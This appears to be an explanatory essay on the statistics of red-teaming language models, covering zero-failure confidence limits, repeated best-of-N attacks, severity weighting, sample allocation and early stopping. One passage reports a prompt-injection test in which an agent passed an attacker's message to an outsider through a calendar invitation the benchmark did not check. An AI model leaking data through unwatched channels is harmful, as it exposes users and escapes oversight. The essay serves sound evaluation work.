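A treatment aimed at a common warning sign can increase deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the CAST trial, in which 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack received either a placebo or drugs meant to suppress premature heartbeats. Because the researchers counted deaths as well as heartbeats, they discovered that the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

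### What a test without failures rules out

A separate estimate for biological weapons would measure the right quantity, but a small test can't measure it well. The mitigation triples the failure rate, from 1% to 3%, yet about 44% of tests with 20 prompts per version would find no failures in either version. Detecting this rise with 80% power would take about 770 prompts per version.

If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

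p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

No failures in 20 tests is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, and no failures in 200 with a rate of up to 1.5%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 15% and 1.5%, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

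Pooling the clean results from several categories doesn't remove the uncertainty about each one. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts in each of ten categories and finds no failures. The upper limit of 1.5% from all 200 tests applies to the average failure rate. If nine of the categories never fail, the tenth could still have a rate of 13.9%, and partial pooling could make that rate look lower.

These limits also hold only if the judge detects every failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge missed 21 of the 48 responses that a human annotator labelled as successful attacks. If a judge misses this share of failures, a result of zero recorded failures in 20 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%.

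In another of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence that removed dangerous tools, including email, reduced the recorded attack success rate to zero in 55 episodes. But in one episode the agent passed the attacker's message to an outsider through a calendar invitation, which the benchmark didn't count because it checked only for an email.

A best guess at the failure rate is different from the upper limit, and it depends on the team's starting assumptions. After 20 clean tests, a Bayesian estimate is 4.5% if the team starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using what is already known, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If earlier evidence suggests a rate of about 1% and carries as much weight as 100 tests, 20 clean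 results lower the estimate only to about 0.8%. Using earlier evidence is sensible for a familiar harm, but a team facing a new kind of attack may have none that is relevant.

### How far a clean result can change the odds

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that risk is elevated rather than acceptable, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but readers can check the calculations.

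By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Suppose the system either never fails or fails at rate p. A clean result is certain under the first hypothesis and has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the second. It therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first by

1/(1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 tests, this factor is about 20 if p is 1%, so a team that began with even odds would become 95% confident that the system never fails. If p is 0.01%, the factor is only 1.03, and the same team would become 51% confident.

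Kaur calls (1 − p)ⁿ the false-certification probability and calculates that 299 prompts bring it below 5% when p is 1%, which agrees with the factor of 20. But the paper's main examples compare p with p/2, because safety reports usually claim an improvement rather than perfection. The factor is then [(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ, which is much smaller.

| Failure rate, p | Chance of a clean result in 300 tests | Factor against "never fails" | Factor against half the rate | Tests for false certification below 5% |
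|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20 | 4.5 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1.35 | 1.16 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 29,956 |

Kaur applies these formulas to eight evaluation suites of between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them exceed the 299 prompts needed at a failure rate of 1%, but none reaches the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. If a model's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59% of the time. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models with 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model, more than any of the suites has.

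The audit concerns the size of the suites more than their quality, because Kaur assumes the failure rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite. One of the eight suites, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test for needless refusals, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also treats the prompts as independent. If they came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, AdvBench would be equivalent to only about 274 independent prompts, which is too few even at a failure rate of 1%.

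Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. For example, if the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the team should expect about five failures or about three, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. For a catastrophic harm, the team may want to know whether the system can produce the dangerous output at all. One reproducible failure would answer that question, which clean tests cannot do however many the team runs.

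### A 1% average when attackers can try again

An average failure rate of 1% can mean that every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts always fail. After 100 independent tries of each prompt, 63% of prompts will have failed at least once in the first case, but only 1% in the second. The table adds two cases in between.

| Failure rates behind the 1% average | Share with a failure after 1 try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
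|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Rates vary moderately between prompts | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Rates vary widely between prompts | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test that tries each prompt once can't distinguish these cases, so a team that wants to know about persistent attackers needs repeated runs as well as new prompts.

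A mitigation can lower the average failure rate but make failures more likely over repeated tries. Suppose 2% of prompts always fail without the mitigation and the rest never do, but every prompt fails 1% of the time with it. The average rate halves, but the share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 independent tries rises from 2% to 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. When sampled 10,000 times per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The settings differed slightly, because the single answers used the model's most likely words and the repeated ones used random sampling. Judging errors also accumulate with repetition.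 Over 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict results for many tries from fewer. They assume that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of prompts with at least one failure in N tries is then approximately

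1 − C/N^α

where C depends on α and β. The smaller α is, the more slowly this share approaches 100%. The two middle rows of the table use α = 1 and α = 0.1.

From 100 tries on each of 159 prompts, the model predicted the share of prompts that would fail at least once in 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, partly because this method predicts that a prompt with no failures in 100 tries will never fail. In every experiment, at least 72% of prompts had failed after 1,000 tries, so the model may not be as accurate for harms that remain rare.

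For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress an agent keeps after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, each tested ten times without a success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, that number falls to 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test.

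### Severity weights

Severity weights address the objection to averages, but someone has to choose them. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) gives weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to harms of low, medium and high severity. If spam had a weight of 1/3 and biological weapons a weight of 1, the mitigation in the first example would appear to halve the total harm. With weights of 1 and 10,000, it more than doubles the harm. A team should therefore publish its weights and the ratio between them at which its conclusion would change, which is 990 here.

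Weights also magnify the noise in the grave category. The true increase in weighted harm is about 18,000 per 10,000 attacks. If the team tests 200 prompts per version in each of the two categories, its estimate of that increase would have a standard error of about 14,000, nearly all from the biological weapons prompts. The weighted score is therefore more relevant than the average but far less precise, unless the team runs many more tests in the grave category.

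*SHARP* (2026) instead reports the average risk score of the worst 5% of prompts. This requires graded scores, because with yes-or-no results the worst 5% would all be failures whenever the attack success rate was above 5%. In a test of 200 prompts, the average would also be based on only ten of them.

### Pass marks for grave categories

A team can also set a separate pass-or-fail requirement for each grave category, so that no improvement on spam can compensate for a failure on weapons. How strict this requirement is depends on the number of tests. If a system must have no failures in 20 tests, one that fails 3% of the time would pass 54% of the time. If it must have no failures in 300 tests, a system that fails 1% of the time would pass only 5% of the time, but one that fails 0.1% of the time would be rejected 26% of the time.

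The pass mark still depends on the stakes. Kaur derives it from the harm of deploying an unsafe system relative to the harm of a needless delay. If the first is 100 times the second and the team starts from even odds, a clean result has to raise the odds that the system is safe by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate then takes 915 prompts with no failures, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097. I think a pass mark is the better safeguard for grave harms, provided the team states the failure rate it can rule out. For the rarest harms, though, that rate will be too high for the test alone to justify deployment.

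### Evidence beyond counting prompts

Kaur's formula shows why a skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds in favour of safety rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Fixed prompts that cause failures 0.1% of the time in unsafe systems and 0.05% in acceptable ones would need about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These success rates are invented, and a real team would have to measure them, for example by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one test even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the last.

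Testing safeguards separately can also help. If a model and its input filter each pass all 300 tests, the upper limit on each failure rate is about 1%. If they fail independently, the chance of both failing is at most about 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 tests to establish directly. But independence is a strong assumption, because a disguised request that gets past the filter may also get a harmful response from the model.

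Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure rare failures on a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as 0.01 of a failure. This approach matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has and most outside testers don't.

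In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to untested prompts. They calculate the probability that each test prompt produces a chosen harmful output, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the forecast is 1%, the true risk could therefore be 0.1% or 10%. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so its forecasts don't account for an attacker who invents a new technique.

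## How to divide a red-team budget

After setting aside tests for the most serious harms, a team has to divide the rest of its budget among the other categories. The best division depends on what the team will report. A precise average requires running most of the tests in the categories with the most use, while separate estimates for each category require roughly equal numbers of tests.

### Proportional and equal sampling

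The earlier test of 400 responses gave ten categories equal weight. Suppose instead that one category has half of all use and the other nine share the rest, about 5.6% each. The team still has 200 prompts per version, and V, the sum of the two versions' variances, is still 0.3375 in every category. If a category with share q gets n prompts per version, it contributes

q²V/n

to the variance of the average effect. Adding the ten contributions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average. The standard error of a category's own effect is √(V/n), as before.

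| Division | Prompts per version, large category | Prompts per version, each small category | Standard error of average (points) | Standard error, large category | Standard error, each small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 100 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 60 | 15.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 14.7 |
| Proportional to square root of use | 50 | 16.7 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
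| Equal | 20 | 20 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

With equal sampling, the team would need 2.8 times as many prompts to estimate the average as precisely as with proportional sampling. The team would also have to weight each category's result by its share of use, because an unweighted average of equal samples would reflect a different mix of attacks.

The middle rows are good compromises. Splitting the budget half and half raises the standard error of the average by only 0.4 points, but gives the small categories more than half of the improvement they would get from equal sampling. The survey textbook *Chapter 3 Stratification* describes this kind of division, in which every group gets a minimum and the rest is spread to suit the overall estimate.

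A team can also start from the precision it wants. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) shows how to find the smallest sample that meets a precision limit for every group and another for the whole population. In this example, about 250 prompts per version, 25% more than the team has, would achieve a precision of 4.1 points for the average and 13.0 points for each small category.

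Partial pooling makes the division less important. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, studied surveys that combine each area's own result with a broader estimate. They recommend sampling by the square root of an area's size if errors count in proportion to size and the national figure has no priority. But with a spread of effects (T) of 8 points, the red team would do slightly better with proportional sampling. If errors are weighted by use and the average is treated as known, the typical error of the partially pooled estimates is 6.1 points with proportional sampling, 6.4 with the square-root rule and 6.8 with equal sampling. Estimates for the small categories rely mainly on the average, so extra prompts there change little.

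### Neyman allocation

So far every category has had the same variance. In real tests the variances differ because attack success rates differ. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found lower average success rates for physical harms than for the other two kinds of risk it simulated, whichever model was attacked.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a sample when variances differ. Adding one prompt per version to a category reduces the variance of the average by about (qσ/n)², where q is the category's share of use and σ = √V is its standard deviation. If this reduction is larger in one category than in another, the team can lower the variance by moving a prompt from the second to the first. The variance is lowest when qσ/n is the same in every category, so the best n is proportional to qσ. This rule, called Neyman allocation, is the same as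 proportional sampling if the standard deviations are equal.

Neyman allocation usually brings a modest gain for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose attack success falls from 10% to 5% in half of all use and from 50% to 25% in the other half. Neyman allocation would put 64% of the prompts in the second half, where results are noisier, and reduce the variance of the estimated average by 7% compared with an even split.

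When prompts differ in cost, the formula divides qσ by the square root of the cost. If an expert-written biology prompt costs nine times as much as a fraud prompt, biology gets a third as many prompts as it otherwise would.

Neyman allocation can give too few prompts to the categories that matter most when the quantity being estimated ignores severity. In the earlier example with spam and biological weapons, the biological weapons category had only 1% of attacks and a small standard deviation, because its success rate was low. It would get less than one prompt out of 200. If the team instead reported severity-weighted harm, with the earlier weight of 10,000, the same formula would give the category 194 of the 200.

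### Learning the standard deviations

The team doesn't know the standard deviations before it tests. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) used a smaller model to estimate them. The smaller model answered every question ten times, and they sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers differed in meaning. They then used its consistency within each group to estimate how variable the larger model's results would be.

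On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, this method's mean squared error was 83.7% of the error from uniform random sampling, averaged over five budgets. Proportional sampling from the same five groups reached 91.4%, so about half of the improvement came from grouping the questions and half from the allocation. An ideal allocation that used the true standard deviations reached 82.8%, but its difference from this method is too small to interpret. With a budget of 100 answers, this method appeared to beat the ideal, probably because of noise in the simulations.

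The method is also conservative. The estimated standard deviations cannot exceed 0.5, and the method adds 0.75 to each, so it never samples one group at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. All the tests measured accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Red teams mostly evaluate open-ended answers, which Liu and colleagues regard as a remaining difficulty.

The alternative is to estimate the standard deviations during the test. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, June 2026) starts with a few observations in each group. Before each new observation, the method randomly draws a plausible variance for each group based on that group's data, then samples the group where another observation would help most if those variances were correct. A group with little data sometimes gets a high draw, so the method keeps returning to it until its variance is clearer.

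In simulations with five groups, the squared error of Morikawa and colleagues' method stayed within about 5% of the ideal for continuous losses and about 15% for yes-or-no errors. Equal sampling was 36% to 49% worse than the ideal for yes-or-no errors. They also replayed real errors made by a classifier of online comments, and their method stayed within about 8% of the ideal.

The simpler approach is to estimate the variances once, from a small first stage, and then treat them as true. For yes-or-no errors, this produced 4 to 38 times the ideal squared error, because a small first stage can miss rare outcomes. For example, if a red-team category's attack success rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, a first stage with 8 prompts per version has a 54% chance of recording no successful attacks. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the category would get no more prompts.

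The same danger arises when a team divides prompts between the two versions of its system. Cai and Rafi (2022) show in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that, after a small pilot, Neyman allocation can be less precise than an even split, particularly when the two variances are similar. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, ran simulations based on four field experiments. In the two-arm simulations, an even split gave a variance at most 0.84% above the ideal. After a pilot of 30 observations, Neyman allocation had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because it sometimes left an arm with no further observations.

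If attacks succeed 30% of the time against the unprotected version and 15% against the protected one, giving the unprotected version 56% of the prompts yields the most precise estimate of the difference. An even split raises the variance of that estimate by only 1.5%, so the team should keep it.

Yamin proposes a rule that departs from an even split only as far as a pilot justifies, and suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of n, or about 54 out of 400 responses. The rule extends to tests divided into groups, but it keeps to its default split until the pilot is informative. In Yamin's simulation with groups, a pilot of 500 observations captured only 47% of the possible gain, so a pilot of 54 responses spread over ten categories and two versions would probably change little.

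### Stopping early

A team that checks its results after every batch may want to stop as soon as the mitigation clearly works. With ordinary confidence intervals, this raises the risk of a false positive. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated comparisons with no true difference and stopped each one as soon as a 95% interval lay above zero. This produced a false positive in 16.4% of runs, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

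A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of intervals wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the team checks the results. A September 2026 paper by Hait compares two ways of using these sequences when a test covers several groups.

In the pooled design, the team draws each prompt from the target mix, sends it to both systems and keeps one confidence sequence for the average difference. The guarantee covers only the average for that mix, not the result for any single category. In the stratified design, the team keeps a separate sequence for every category, all valid at the same time. It can then report each category, or change the mix after seeing the data, and still stop at any time.

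These extra guarantees require many more tests. With J equal categories, each gets only 1/J of the tests, so its interval is √J times as wide as the pooled one. The design then averages the lower ends and the upper ends of the category intervals. This allows for errors in the same direction in every category, so the combined interval is still √J times as wide. Each category's sequence also needs a confidence level above 95% for all of them to hold together at 95%, which widens the intervals further. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, ten categories need at least ten times as many tests to match the pooled interval's width.

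Hait measured the difference by replaying published answers from two language models on an exam with 57 subjects. The better model led by 9.8 percentage points when all subjects had equal weight. The pooled design needed a median of 305 paired tests to show that it was ahead, and the best stratified design needed 30,385. Even then, the stratified design had settled only the overall comparison, not necessarily which model was better in each subject.

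The ratio of 100 does not apply to stratifying in general. Hait notes that sharper methods, which the replay did not include, can combine evidence across groups when the team needs only the overall result. A team unsure of its target mix can also name several plausible mixes in advance, which takes fewer tests than stratifying. In the replay, showing that the same model led under three similar mixes took a median of 285 paired tests, compared with about 200 for one mix under the same one-sided rule.

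Even pooled early stopping may not suit a small budget. In a simulation with four groups and a true difference of 7.3 points, the pooled design that sampled from the target mix took a median of 965 pairs to stop, while a fixed-size test would need about 403 pairs for 80% power. The two designs offer different guarantees, as Hait points out, but a team limited to 200 pairs will usually do better to fix the size in advance and analyse the results once.

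### A two-stage plan for 400 responses

A team with a fixed total can still adjust the test partway through. In the example with one large category and nine small ones, the team could use 120 of its 200 prompts per version for a first stage that is roughly proportional but has at least 8 prompts in every category. The large category would get 48. The team would then use the other 80 either to refine the estimate of the average or to test one or two categories it had already named.

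| Use of the last 80 prompts per version | Standard error of average (points) | Standard error of a named small category |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet used | 5.4 | 20.5 |
| Refine the average | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| Test two named categories | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Test one named category | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The minimum of 8 prompts per category does not make the estimate of the average any worse. Proportional sampling would give each small category about 11 of the 200 prompts, so the second stage can restore the proportions exactly.

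If the mitigation must be either on or off for all requests, the team should estimate the average effect more precisely. If the team can switch it off for one category of request and has a specific reason to doubt that it works there, it should test that category. With two named categories, the estimate for each predicts its true effect better than the average does once that effect is more than 6.6 points from the average. In the equally weighted test, the threshold is 12.3 points.

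A team loses more precision by wrongly choosing to refine the average than by wrongly choosing to test specific categories. If it tests two categories that turn out to be ordinary, the standard error of the average is 5.2 points instead of 4.1. If it refines the average and one of those categories is a real exception, the standard error for that category is 17.4 points instead of 8.4. A team with good reason to suspect a category should therefore usually test it. Even then, the 95% interval extends about 16 points on either side of the estimate, although sending the same prompts to both versions could reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

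The plan also assumes that the team will analyse the results only once. If the team runs an ordinary 5% test after the first stage and again at the end, and can declare success either time, its chance of a false positive rises to about 8%.

### What the first stage cannot show

The first stage is too small to show reliably whether effects vary across categories, which would favor testing categories next, or are similar, which would favor refining the average. Even the full test of 400 responses was too small to estimate T reliably. With 8 prompts per version in each of the nine small categories, a standard test for differences between those categories would detect a T of 8 only about 10% of the time, and it would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none.

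The first stage can still reveal a very large failure, a faulty judge or an average far from the team's threshold. But the team needs other reasons for testing particular categories.

Earlier tests of the same mitigation are the best source for estimating T, the spread of effects across categories. If the true T were 8 points, three tests of a previous model, each with ten precisely measured categories, would give an estimate of roughly 7 to 9. That estimate is useful only if effects vary about as much on the new model. Published results can give a rougher starting value. For example, the 13-model test of a safety prompt suggests a spread of about 7 points.

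Survey statisticians face the same gap, and fill in unknown values from earlier research on the same subject or from a model based on a small preliminary sample (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017, *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*). A red team could similarly run its whole test on a cheaper model with the same mitigation. But even if results from a small model predict which questions are hard, they may not predict how a mitigation behaves. Zhang and colleagues found a defence that helped one model and harmed another.

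Knowing how the mitigation works, such as which requests a filter was trained on, can be more useful than any estimate of T because it suggests which categories to name. Without such evidence, the team should refine the average and admit that it knows little about the spread.

### Naming categories before the results

The standard errors for named categories are valid only if the team chose those categories without looking at the first-stage results. Suppose all nine small categories have the same true effect, and the team picks whichever looks worst after 8 prompts per version. That category's estimate will be about 30 points too low on average, purely by chance. If the team then adds 40 new prompts per version and combines the two stages, the estimate will still be about 5 points too low on average. The team can remove this bias by estimating the effect from the new prompts alone, which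 raises the standard error from 8.4 to 9.2 points.

A short list of categories also makes real effects easier to establish. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, a team testing two named categories needs an estimate at least about 19 points from zero. A team testing all ten, with 20 prompts per version in each category, needs about 36 points.

Naming the categories is not enough, because a team can still change what counts as a success or which prompts belong to a category. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their success criteria from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating them. In one of their comparisons, the choice of judge and cut-off changed which model looked more robust. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* uses a language model to sort harms into categories and warns that another classifier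 could have given completely different results.

The team should therefore choose the judge, the cut-off and the category of every prompt before collecting any responses, and write down why it named each category. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, offer an "Evaluation Card" for recording and justifying such choices. The team should treat a surprising result in an unnamed category as a reason to run a new test with new prompts.
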